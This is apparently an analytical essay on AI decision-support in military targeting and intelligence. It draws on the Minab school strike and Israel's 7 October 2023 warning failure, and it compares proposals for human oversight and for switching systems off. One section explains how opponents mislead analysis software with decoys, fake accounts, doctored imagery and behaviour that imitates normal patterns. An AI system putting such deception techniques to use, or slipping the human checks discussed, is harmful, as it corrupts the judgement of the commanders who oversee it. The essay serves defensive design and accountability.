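Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Biden administration had expanded civilian-protection work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The teams map where civilians live and gather, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. No one from Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site.

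These specialists would have approached the site differently from the other reviewers, because looking for schools was part of their job. Bloomberg could not establish whether their review would have been enough to raise doubts. It also found that staff cuts only partly explained their absence. Officials had decided not to involve the team in planning and operations, so restoring the staff would not have helped unless that decision was also reversed.

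Even a full team would have struggled to check every target. At two hours a target, ten people can check 40 targets in a working day and need 25 days for 1,000. One person would need 250 days. The team would have had to choose which sites to examine, and might not have chosen a building that the database listed as military.

#### Comparison with public maps

Software could make that selection by comparing every target with public maps and websites. This safeguard fits the facts of Minab most closely, because the school was on Google Maps, had its own website and, according to a Reuters investigation, was active on social media. The comparison would not have depended on a 2019 remark or on anyone's suspicion. Some targeting experts support the idea, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June.

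The extra work would probably be manageable. If the software flagged one target in ten because a school, clinic or mosque appeared at or near the coordinates, analysts would have 100 sites to examine. At two hours each, that would take 25 shifts, instead of 250 for all 1,000 targets. Some flags would be false, since a map marker can be on the wrong side of a wall. The Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so an analyst would have had to look at an image to see which building the marker referred to.

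The check cannot show that a target is free of civilians, because many schools and clinics in poorer or more secretive places do not appear on public maps. A planner who sees no flag may assume that no civilians are there, the same mistake that Central Command's staff allegedly made with Maven. An enemy could also add a false school to a map to protect a base, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not to automatic removal of the target.

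It would also have been another warning to commanders who, according to CNN, were already setting warnings aside. A firmer rule would keep any fixed target off the list until an analyst has examined a recent image and resolved any flag. Some genuine military targets would then be left out of the first day's strikes, which planners who hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond would see as a serious drawback. The delay would matter less for a single building at the edge of a compound, because it would still be there when the new image arrived.

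## Deception and the Israeli warning failure of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed more than 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Senior Israeli intelligence officers had received several warnings before the attack and rejected them, whereas at Minab an analyst's remark about the target never reached the commanders.

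Most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from the Israeli military's investigations of itself. The military released summaries of its main inquiries in February 2025. A panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed these inquiries and gave five a failing grade, including the one on the night before the attack. Ynetnews reported that the panel found investigators often lacked expertise. In October 2026, chief of staff Eyal Zamir said the military was concluding its investigations. Israel still had no independent state commission at that point.

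### What Israel had collected

The most important document was a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages, which the Israeli military code-named Jericho Wall. In the plan, drones would knock out cameras and communications before fighters attacked villages and bases on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday. The attack came on a day that was both, and it followed the plan almost exactly, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from an American research institute. The study was based largely on press reports and was written before the military published its inquiries.

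Israeli intelligence had received information about a Hamas attack plan since 2016 or 2017, and distributed the version called Jericho Wall in 2022. The senior officers who saw that version did not know about the earlier ones, so they treated it as new and missed how long Hamas had been developing the plan. These are preliminary findings of a separate inquiry into the plan. Israel's public broadcaster reported them, and *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ*, an article in Felesteen, a Gaza newspaper close to Hamas, relayed the report. Herzi Halevi, chief of staff on the day of the attack, had known nothing about Jericho Wall, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

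The analyst who translated the plan into Hebrew worked for Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The military identifies her only as V. In July 2023 she wrote to colleagues that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, had rehearsed the plan in front of senior observers. They had practised shooting down aircraft and seizing a kibbutz, and shouted a verse that she recognised as the plan's opening line.

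On 26 September the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, discussed how it would recognise the start of such a raid. Ynet's *3 שנים אחרי, הנגדת ו' סוף-סוף קיבלה הכרה מצה"ל* reports that nobody invited V., although her pressure had led to the discussion. She had identified 11 Nukhba exercises and eight covering wider areas. Before the discussion, she told the division that analysts had fully examined only four of the exercises and had given about 90 per cent of the material only a first listen, apparently because they were short-staffed. She and her commander wrote that Hamas had already practised the plan and could use it, and that existing sources might not give enough warning to stop an attack. Others on the division's intelligence staff saw the exercises as routine training for a distant goal, and their view prevailed.

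The border observers, most of them young women doing military service, watched the fence through cameras and sensors. Hanauer and Connell recount that the observers reported fighters practising on replicas of observation posts and a tank, and people in civilian clothes approaching the fence with maps. These visits increased from once or twice a week to every day. Superiors told one observer that the people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

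Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had a credible source in Gaza who warned of an attack planned for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Its managers expected more intelligence to arrive if the attack was real, and did not pass the warning to their superiors.

The last signs came from mobile phones, as Hamas members gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards from the evening of 5 October. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Shin Bet's agents dismissed this because a similar number had become active in the same period a year earlier. At 4:30 on the morning of the attack, the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies on the worrying signs and a team went south, but this response was far too small.

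### Sensors, a fixed belief and deception

One explanation is that Israel depended too much on sensors and intercepts. The $1.5 billion barrier around Gaza carried motion sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. It could have given only a few minutes' warning, and Hamas cut the power to the sensors or destroyed them at the start of the attack. According to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), the military acknowledged that it had designed the barrier for mass protests and small incursions, yet counted on it to help prevent a large invasion. Israel also had few human sources in Gaza, partly because it lost easy access to the territory after evacuating its settlers in 2005.

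But Israel had also been cutting its technical collection on Gaza. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, and in 2021 it decided to pause collection on Gaza overnight and at weekends. Dependence on technology helps to explain why the defenders had so little time once the attack began, but not why officers rejected the warnings they already had.

The fixed belief that Hamas was deterred explains this much better. Senior officers thought that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and keep the economic benefits of calm, and that it could not mount a large invasion. One of them called the exercise that V. described "completely imaginary". When mid-ranking analysts reported in September that Hamas was willing to escalate, Southern Command's top intelligence officer replied, "It's not going to happen." According to Israel National News, Turgeman's panel concluded that units had high-quality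 information that could have prompted a warning, so the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. The belief also affected what Israel collected, since Unit 8200 had stopped monitoring the handheld radios, which it considered a waste of effort.

Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, when its military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack without stronger air power and explained away the preparations for the Yom Kippur War. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees several of the same habits in 2023, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy. He also blames confidence in technology over cultural understanding. An Israeli military official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* said there had been no deep discussion over the years of the question "What if we are wrong?"

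The SIM cards illustrate how two officers can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Suppose, with invented figures, that activating dozens of cards is 20 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. An officer who starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack should raise it to about 2 per cent. One who has accepted V.'s warning and starts at 1 in 50 should raise it to about 29 per cent. Even 2 per cent might have justified waking the troops on the border, since losing a night's sleep is a minor harm compared with being unprepared for an attack.

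Political priorities reinforced the belief, because Israel's leaders considered Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent than Gaza. Hanauer and Connell report that the army had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three at the Gaza border on the day of the attack.

The third explanation is deliberate deception. The Israeli military concluded that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception", according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared to attack. Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that it also revived border protests as a distraction in the month before the attack and kept completely quiet for the final 24 hours.

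This evidence is substantial, but officers who missed an attack have a reason to emphasise the enemy's cunning. Hamas was also surprisingly open, rehearsing within sight of the border and producing a television series with scenes much like the eventual attack. Observers can get used to repeated rehearsals, but it is less clear whether Hamas intended this or simply needed to train. The deception worked on officers who already believed what Hamas wanted them to believe, but it did not fool V. or many of the observers.

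### How far the case bears on machine analysis

Dependence on technical collection differs from reliance on machine-generated analysis. Cameras and radio receivers supply data, but in the events described above people did the watching, listening, translating and interpreting. None of the six main causes that Turgeman's panel identified was a faulty assessment by software.

The closest link to machine-generated analysis is speech-to-text software. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Roni Numa, the retired general in charge of the Jericho Wall inquiry, as saying he was shocked that serious people in some units had believed the software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who understood the culture. In the quoted remarks, he did not claim that the units had replaced their listeners or that a poor transcript had hidden a warning. V.'s work supports his point about expertise.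 A transcript might have preserved the verse that the fighters shouted, but a reader who did not know the plan would have learned little from it.

Software might also have helped V. It could have transcribed the recordings that analysts had heard only once, searched them for phrases from the plan, and linked the 2022 document to its earlier versions. This would have given her more evidence, but the officers who disagreed with her already accepted that the exercises had taken place. They disputed what the exercises meant, and they would have received the extra transcripts too. A model trained on their past assessments might have learned to label the exercises "routine".

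The case therefore provides little evidence about how well machines analyse intelligence, but a good deal about the value of promising to keep people in the process. People with relevant knowledge were involved, but others with more authority overruled them. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli military intelligence had few formal ways to bring dissenting views into its assessments, and that its hierarchy led officials to stifle dissent, especially from women.

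Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. Senior officers receive many warnings, and to judge fairly how they handled this one, an investigator would need to know how many similar warnings had proved false. Still, an officer who doubts a warning can take precautions anyway. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* that the military now says it will prepare for surprise attacks based on what an enemy can do, not what it seems to intend, and will update its scenarios every six months. This approach depends less on judging the enemy's intentions, but it is expensive because most enemies can do far more than they intend.

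### How an opponent can mislead software

Cognitive advantage is relative, so an opponent can also gain it by corrupting the other side's analysis. Decoys are the oldest method. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm successfully found an inflatable tank that served as the practice target. In a war, the same detection would be a mistake. A person might notice that the tank had left no tracks and that no fuel trucks visited it, but an image detector that uses only shape would miss these signs.

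Planted content can mislead software that reads text and images from the internet. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, a War on the Rocks article, Krohley (2025) warns that AI agents can run thousands of false accounts, each with its own history and style, and can produce doctored video and satellite images of deployments that never happened, as well as news articles with invented sources. He gives no figures on how often such material has misled a military staff.

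Deception is most dangerous when software treats repetition as confirmation. If one operator uses 500 accounts to report a convoy that does not exist, a program that counts the accounts separately will find overwhelming support for the false report. False satellite images are a serious problem for staff who collect images online, but less so for a force that takes its own and keeps a secure record of them. False material may help an opponent even if analysts do not believe it, because enough of it may lead them to discount true reports as well.

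Behaviour that imitates normal patterns is harder to counter, because every observation may be accurate. Anomaly-detection software compares current activity with past activity. If it had treated the previous year's SIM card activations as normal, it could have dismissed the new ones, as Shin Bet's agents did. Software that keeps updating its baseline can also miss a gradual increase. The border visits might have looked ordinary compared with the previous week, but not with the previous year. Quiet can mislead software that issues alerts only when activity rises.

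Software has some advantages over people in detecting deception. Developers can test it against thousands of decoys and correct it, and unlike an analyst, it has no career reason to defend an old assessment. But developers can only test it against tricks they have thought of, and an opponent will look for others.

### Anchoring machines in human reports

Krohley, an intelligence analysis specialist who founded the firm FrontLine Advisory, proposes two defences. The first is for the US military to use its own AI agents to detect manipulated content and false accounts. He considers this necessary but insufficient, so the second is for people with first-hand access to write reports in a consistent, structured form and feed them into platforms such as Maven.

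Krohley complains that the military has treated its soldiers as sensors that collect data for others to interpret. He wants units to be trained in common methods of analysis and required to produce regular assessments. Academic researchers would work beside them in the field and write quickly enough to inform operations. He is concerned above all with local politics and society, which he thinks platforms built to track enemy forces largely ignore.

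Such reports could give staff good reason to investigate online posts, for example when hundreds of posts describe a convoy on a road but an officer stationed there saw nothing. A consistent format would also make changes easier to see. The Israeli observers' reports of people with maps could have become a chart of visits per week, which a superior would have found harder to dismiss than one soldier's impression.

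The best argument for the proposal is that people and machines can fail in different ways. A decoy that looks real in a satellite image may not fool a farmer who walks past it, and bribing the farmer to lie does not change the image. An opponent who has to falsify both the image and the farmer's report must make them consistent with each other.

Human reporting is slow, however. Someone who visits a town once a week cannot report as quickly as a drone. If the enemy controls the roads, they cannot visit at all, and the force has to recruit sources secretly, which takes time and endangers those sources. First-hand reports are therefore better suited to facts that change slowly, such as who runs a district or what a building is used for, than to the position of a missile launcher.

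People also make mistakes, and may report what their superiors want to hear. Krohley criticises existing military templates as reductive forms, but his own consistent format could become equally reductive. Tighter limits on answers make a form easier for software to use but leave less room for odd details, such as a shouted verse. A good form would keep some free text and separate what the writer saw from what they inferred.

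Human sources can also mislead, either because they work for the other side or because they honestly repeat a false story. Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, believed that success depended on total surprise, so an honest source in Hamas's lower ranks might have reported that no attack was coming. Calling human reports "ground truth", as Krohley does, could lead a platform to give them too much weight. One planted source might then do more damage than a thousand false accounts. Human reports need a record of their provenance and of the source's past accuracy, just as machine output does.

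Krohley wants decision-makers to be able to check machine output against human knowledge of the situation. The Gaza Division already had much of that knowledge in September 2023, from V., her commander and the border observers. Better reports would have helped only if the officers who disagreed with V. had been required to respond to her evidence before the division settled on its assessment.

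## Competing designs for keeping judgement in command

The Gaza Division failed partly because of how it was organised, and a headquarters that adopts analysis software faces similar organisational questions. It must decide who sees the output, who may challenge it, and who can stop the software if it goes wrong. Several recent proposals offer answers, although they are supported more by argument than by trials.

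### Pfaff's standard of fit

Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI changes who does the thinking in a headquarters as well as how fast they do it. Anthony Pfaff is a retired US Army colonel and philosopher who directs the US Army War College Press, which published the peer-reviewed study. For four years he watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting. He cites the corps's 20-person targeting cell as an example, but Probasco, who reported the same comparison, did not explain what anyone had measured.

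He starts from the idea that people often think with the help of objects. Most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads but can do it on paper, because the paper holds the intermediate steps. In a headquarters, the work is spread across officers, data, models, screens and institutions, and nobody knows everything that goes into an assessment. Testing only the model therefore misses much of what can go wrong.

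Pfaff accepts past accuracy as a basis for trusting an image classifier, since an analyst can look at the picture and check whether it shows a tank. Nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's intentions this way. Even the outcome may not show whether the reasoning was sound, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may work. Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement by its fit, meaning how well it helps people see a situation, explain it and adapt as it changes, and this fit only has to be better than the enemy's.

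He sorts the data into three layers, following an unpublished monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan. Foundational data, such as maps, supply networks and policy, change slowly. Contextual data help commanders understand the wider operation, and situational data come from sensors and units in the field. Software connects the layers by keeping one record for each person, place or thing and adding what each source reports about it, the kind of link that was missing at Minab.

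Pfaff thinks AI is particularly useful for abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation of something surprising. In his example, a group of vehicles is unusually far apart. Dispersed vehicles are harder to detect, so these may be trying to hide. Induction generalises from repeated observations, while deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. It is easy to claim more certainty than an argument supports, and one of Pfaff's own deductions does not hold as written. He argues that all supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys, that these trucks fit that description, and that they are therefore supply trucks. This follows only if no other vehicles fit the description, which he assumes a few lines earlier. An officer who forgot that condition could mistake a relief convoy for a military one.

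#### The framework in one headquarters

The framework has 13 measures in three groups. The following example, with invented details, shows how the battalion headquarters watching the enemy platoon could apply them.

The staff begin with representation. They check that the display is accurate, shows the right amount of detail and can take in new kinds of data, and that it runs without using too much power or giving off signals the enemy could detect. It should also pick out anomalies, show the limits of its knowledge and help people understand the situation. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses:

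F1 = 2 × real anomalies flagged ÷ (all alerts + all real anomalies)

Suppose examiners plant 16 anomalies in an exercise. At one setting, the software raises 20 alerts, of which 12 are real, so it misses four anomalies and raises eight false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, it raises 32 alerts and finds all 16 anomalies, but 16 of the alerts are false alarms. Both settings have an F1 score of 0.67, so the commander can't use the score to choose between them.

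In the inference step that follows, the staff list rival explanations, including one in which nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. In the table, +1 means an explanation accounts for an observation, −1 means the observation counts against the explanation, and 0 means the observation makes no difference.

| Evidence | Main attack | Feint | Ordinary move |
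|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon in an assault position | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rest of its company not seen | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| No supply vehicles behind it | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| New radio traffic in the northern woods | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | +4 | 0 |

The feint is well ahead. An analyst then points out that the drone cannot see under the trees, where the company and its supply vehicles would probably wait. The staff change both of those rows to zero, and the feint's lead over the main attack falls to 2 to 1. If they also disregard the radio traffic, because the enemy could have produced it with a single decoy transmitter, the two explanations are tied. Software could fill in the first table within seconds, but the table's value depends on whether anyone has recorded what the drone cannot see.

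The other measures of inference are coherence, fit with the present situation, and value as a guide to action. The staff test coherence by comparing each explanation with the slower layers of data. For example, a main attack becomes less likely if the only bridge behind the platoon cannot bear a tank. The commander then compares the result with the certainty each action requires. If the explanations score equally, the commander can justify sending another drone, but not committing the reserve.

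The last group concerns adaptation. It covers the quality of decisions, the response to feedback and the ability to reconsider. As new reports arrive, the staff score everything again and watch the trend. If bridging equipment appears behind the platoon and the feint keeps the same lead in the scores, something in the arrangement is failing to adapt. Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision until someone has acted on it.

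Pfaff sets no weights or pass marks, so two headquarters could score the same events differently. A more serious problem is his use of "cognitive resonance" as a central design standard. He takes the term from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as the match, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. But software can match a commander's expectations when both are wrong. A program that labelled Hamas's exercises "routine" would have scored highly because Israel's Southern Command made the same mistake.

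The same point applies to one of Pfaff's own examples, the Vicksburg campaign, in which the Union general Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines behind, against the accepted principles of the time, and took the city. By Pfaff's account, Grant saw possibilities that his subordinate William Sherman did not. A machine that had proposed the plan to Sherman would have scored badly for resonance. Pfaff wants soldiers to challenge machine output, and he warns that judging it by experience can reinforce bias. To be consistent, he would need to distinguish between officers understanding a recommendation and liking it. A headquarters could test understanding by asking officers to explain the reasoning behind a recommendation they have rejected.

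### A supervisor above the cycle

Murray and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement. In their diagram of current practice, people work inside the decision cycle, and the headquarters takes only a few readings of its surroundings. In the model they prefer, people move above the cycle and set the intent, the limits and the criteria for engaging a target. Machines observe, orient and act within those bounds at their own speed, taking readings far more often. People return to direct control at the moment of decision. If they gave up that control too, the headquarters would keep up with events but sacrifice accountability, which Murray and colleagues call "an unacceptable exchange".

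Murray and colleagues report no trial of the model, which is most persuasive for their subject, cognitive warfare, where beliefs and rumours keep changing regardless of what a headquarters does. They borrow a comparison with a flock of starlings, whose pattern shifts as each bird responds to the others.

NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, has a similar plan to feed rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system. It expects the system to let smaller staffs track and validate more targets, and has scheduled trials at exercises from June 2026. If half as many people validated twice as many targets, each target would get a quarter of the human attention it gets now.

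The supervisory model is weakest when the supervisor starts from a wrong premise. Suppose the battalion commander expects an attack along the road and has the system check there for vehicles every two minutes, but the enemy comes through the woods on foot. Checking more often would not help, because the system would still be checking only the road. Similarly, a computer could have read the Minab record every second and found a naval facility each time.

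A mistaken premise could go unnoticed for a long time. If the commander reviews his premises once an hour and has a 40 per cent chance of catching the mistake at each review, he will take two hours on average to catch it, or 60 machine cycles. Reviewing every half hour would halve the delay if he stayed equally alert, but a commander who reviewed continuously would again be working inside the machine's cycle.

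Human control of the final decision only partly solves this, because the commander relies on reports already selected according to the premise. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that human judgement may become procedural rather than reflective as targeting cycles shorten. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that systems that reduce mental load also encourage automation bias. A supervisor who has nothing to do until an approval request arrives seems particularly prone to both.

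A commander could reduce the danger by stating in advance what would prove the premise wrong. An order that assumes "the attack will come by the road" might add that any sign of infantry in the woods suspends the plan. He should also assign the search for such signs to a source outside the machines' control, such as a patrol. This would fit the model well, since the commander already sets the limits within which the machines work.

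### Displays that leave things out

A supervisor is unlikely to question a premise if the screen shows nothing that conflicts with it. A March 2026 white paper hosted by NATO's lessons-learned centre calls this problem "automation momentum", in which filtered displays narrow what a commander can consider.

The narrowing can reinforce itself. Suppose that 40 reports reach the battalion each day and software displays the ten it ranks highest. On the first day, six of the ten are about the road and four are about the woods. The commander is worried about the platoon and mostly opens reports about the road, so the software ranks that subject higher. It displays two reports about the woods the next day, one the day after, and then none. The software has done what its users seemed to want, and every report on the screen may be accurate.

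Explanations and confidence scores would not help an officer notice the omission if they covered only the reports on display. Reading a random sample of the hidden reports might. If five of the 30 hidden reports concern the woods and an officer reads three at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is about 43 per cent. Over three such days, it rises to about 82 per cent.

One objection is that somebody has to filter the information. A commander who tried to read everything would have no time to think, the problem Groen wanted to prevent, and human staffs have always chosen what to pass on. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Sorin Matei and Kyle Reed make selection the purpose of the system. They want AI to condense field reports as they move up the chain of command and to distil guidance for units at the front.

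Filtering is therefore unavoidable, but a headquarters can make its filter open to correction. The display could show how many reports it has left out and on what subjects. The headquarters could also let any analyst send one report a day directly to the commander, however low the filter ranked it. That would have let V. bypass the officers who thought Hamas's exercises were routine.

### Questions to settle before use

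*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most practical of these proposals. It is for commanders who want to use decision-support systems, and it groups the questions they should ask under scope, data, and how people and machines work together.

A commander needs to know a system's scope, meaning what it is for and whether the present situation resembles the one it was trained on. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those about human interactions. Software can calculate how soon the platoon could reach the bridge, but no model can accurately predict whether its commander will send it there. CSET also worries that operators may misuse a very flexible system if nobody has defined its uses. Some staff at Central Command allegedly assumed that Maven would flag stale intelligence. They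 could have learned whether it did from a clear statement of its scope.

The questions about data concern whether the training data support the system's conclusions. War produces few examples to learn from, and enemy deception and sensor placement distort many of them. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, suggests that better AI will make this problem more important. It argues that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier, but a force may not have them.

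CSET warns that language models can produce confident-sounding errors and made-up justifications for them. Stress may make users more likely to accept a model's output or to favour evidence for what they already believe. Organisations can also overestimate the system and so decide hastily or assign too few people.

CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system. It also recommends thorough training for operators, an examination for those involved in lethal operations, and regular recertification for units. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" to teach colleagues about AI, record system flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority, much as the services already do with accidents.

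These criteria are hardest to meet where commanders most want help. A system that predicts what the enemy will do depends on scarce data about human behaviour, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software is. A strict commander might refuse to use AI for this, while a lenient one might note the risks and use it anyway. CSET insists that commanders who use such systems still need human judgement, but that leaves open how much weight they should give the prediction.

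Incident reports have a different limitation, which is that they cover only errors somebody has discovered. Unlike a plane crash, which leaves wreckage, a true warning that software ranked too low may leave no trace. The random sample of hidden reports would also help here, because it would give the responsible AI officer some of these errors to record.

### Choices on which the designs differ

#### Where people review the work

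Pfaff keeps people working inside the cycle. In his opening example, soldiers suggest explanations for a strange formation and then change what the model searches for. Murray and colleagues have people oversee the cycle and make the decision, while much of CSET's advice concerns preparing operators and units beforehand. US Air Force planners have examined particular steps in more detail, mapping more than 50 decision points in command and control to see which suit people and which suit machines, according to AFCEA, the association that publishes SIGNAL Media.

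The experiments on reliance suggest placing human review where the reviewer has information the software lacks. An officer who rechecks every detection made by software that is better at the task may make the results worse, but could contribute much more by asking who last confirmed what is at the site. This favours putting people where information enters the system and before any irreversible action, even if few people work in between.

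#### How uncertainty and dissent appear

Pfaff wants displays to show how uncertain the software's estimates are, for example as a range of probabilities, and staffs to track how often a model meets data unlike its training data. Scoring rival explanations also keeps the less popular ones in view. Murray and colleagues put more emphasis on coherence between a headquarters' understanding and its environment. Coherence is valuable if the headquarters is right, but officers may take their agreement with one another as proof that they have read events correctly, and then see a dissenting analyst as an obstacle.

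Confidence scores made no significant difference in the experiments, so displaying them may not be enough. An objection from a named person would be harder to ignore. Beside the scores for "feint" and "main attack", the display could show that the imagery analyst disagrees because the drone cannot see under the trees. The commander would have to give her a short written answer before committing the reserve. To keep this manageable, a headquarters could require answers only for actions that would be hard to reverse.

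#### When to give up speed

Pfaff is not entirely consistent about speed. He argues that advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not just deciding faster, but in targeting he gives the advantage to whichever side completes the cycle first. Murray and colleagues warn that a slow headquarters may miss its chance to act. CSET leaves the choice to commanders, whose forces should be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

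The battalion commander could estimate the harm from waiting. If a main attack and a feint are equally likely, and sending the reserve towards a feint puts it out of position for 12 hours, he loses six hours on average by sending it at once. If he waits two hours for a drone that recognises 80 per cent of feints and never mistakes a real attack for one, he loses 2.2 hours on average: one from reaching a real attack late and 1.2 from the feints the drone misses. He should therefore wait unless an hour's delay in meeting a real attack is more than 4.8 times as harmful as an hour out of position. The harm from delay would far exceed that against an incoming missile but would usually be small against a fixed building.

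#### Who may switch it off

Under CSET's recommendations, the commander who authorised a system could presumably withdraw it, and the responsible AI officer might warn the commander of a problem. Pfaff wants operators, developers and institutional authorities to recalibrate systems together, but does not name anyone who could stop a system in the meantime. Murray and colleagues give the supervisor control over the limits, but a supervisor who set a wrong limit may be slow to recognise the mistake.

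In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. A force could make this a rule by letting any qualified user suspend a single function and requiring a more senior officer to restore it. Some functions need a substitute before anyone suspends them, because wrongly switching off missile warnings could get people killed. An earlier CSET report describes a further risk in a crisis, when leaders who discover that an AI system is compromised may doubt their other critical capabilities and choose to escalate while they still can.

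The power to switch the system off also affects who answers for mistakes. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for judgement. Pfaff sees a dilemma in preventing this. Commanders who must answer for everything they should have known may avoid useful systems that they cannot fully understand, but if they answer only for what they could have known, an opaque machine can cover for human failure. A clear rule on who may suspend the system would not resolve the dilemma, but it would help an inquiry establish who had the power to stop the system and what that person knew at the time.

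#### How the staff work when it fails

The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, observes that as military AI grows more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from a system failure. The difference matters beyond the repair, because a staff can probably still use the system's earlier assessments after a simple breakdown, but would have to check those too after interference.

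Pfaff prefers systems that rely on local resources, which would let a headquarters keep some functions when it loses its network. He also worries that people will lose skills they no longer use. He retells an account of prehistoric Natufian hunters who killed only male gazelles, choosing the largest, until the gazelles shrank over generations and no longer provided enough food. He would like systems to alert their users to such self-defeating habits, but by the time an alert comes, a staff may have forgotten how to do the work. CSET's regular certification offers a better opportunity to catch lost skills, if each unit has to complete part of the test with the system off.

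A sudden failure would do most harm under the supervisory model, because people cannot take over a cycle that runs at machine speed. If software handles 600 reports a day and the staff can read only 40, somebody has to choose the 40 that matter, preferably before the software fails. O'Callaghan's layers can guide the preparation. Roads, bridges and schools change slowly, so a recent paper copy will stay mostly accurate for weeks, whereas the platoon's position may be wrong within minutes. A battalion that already has the bridges and schools on a paper map can use its patrols and radio time to find the platoon.
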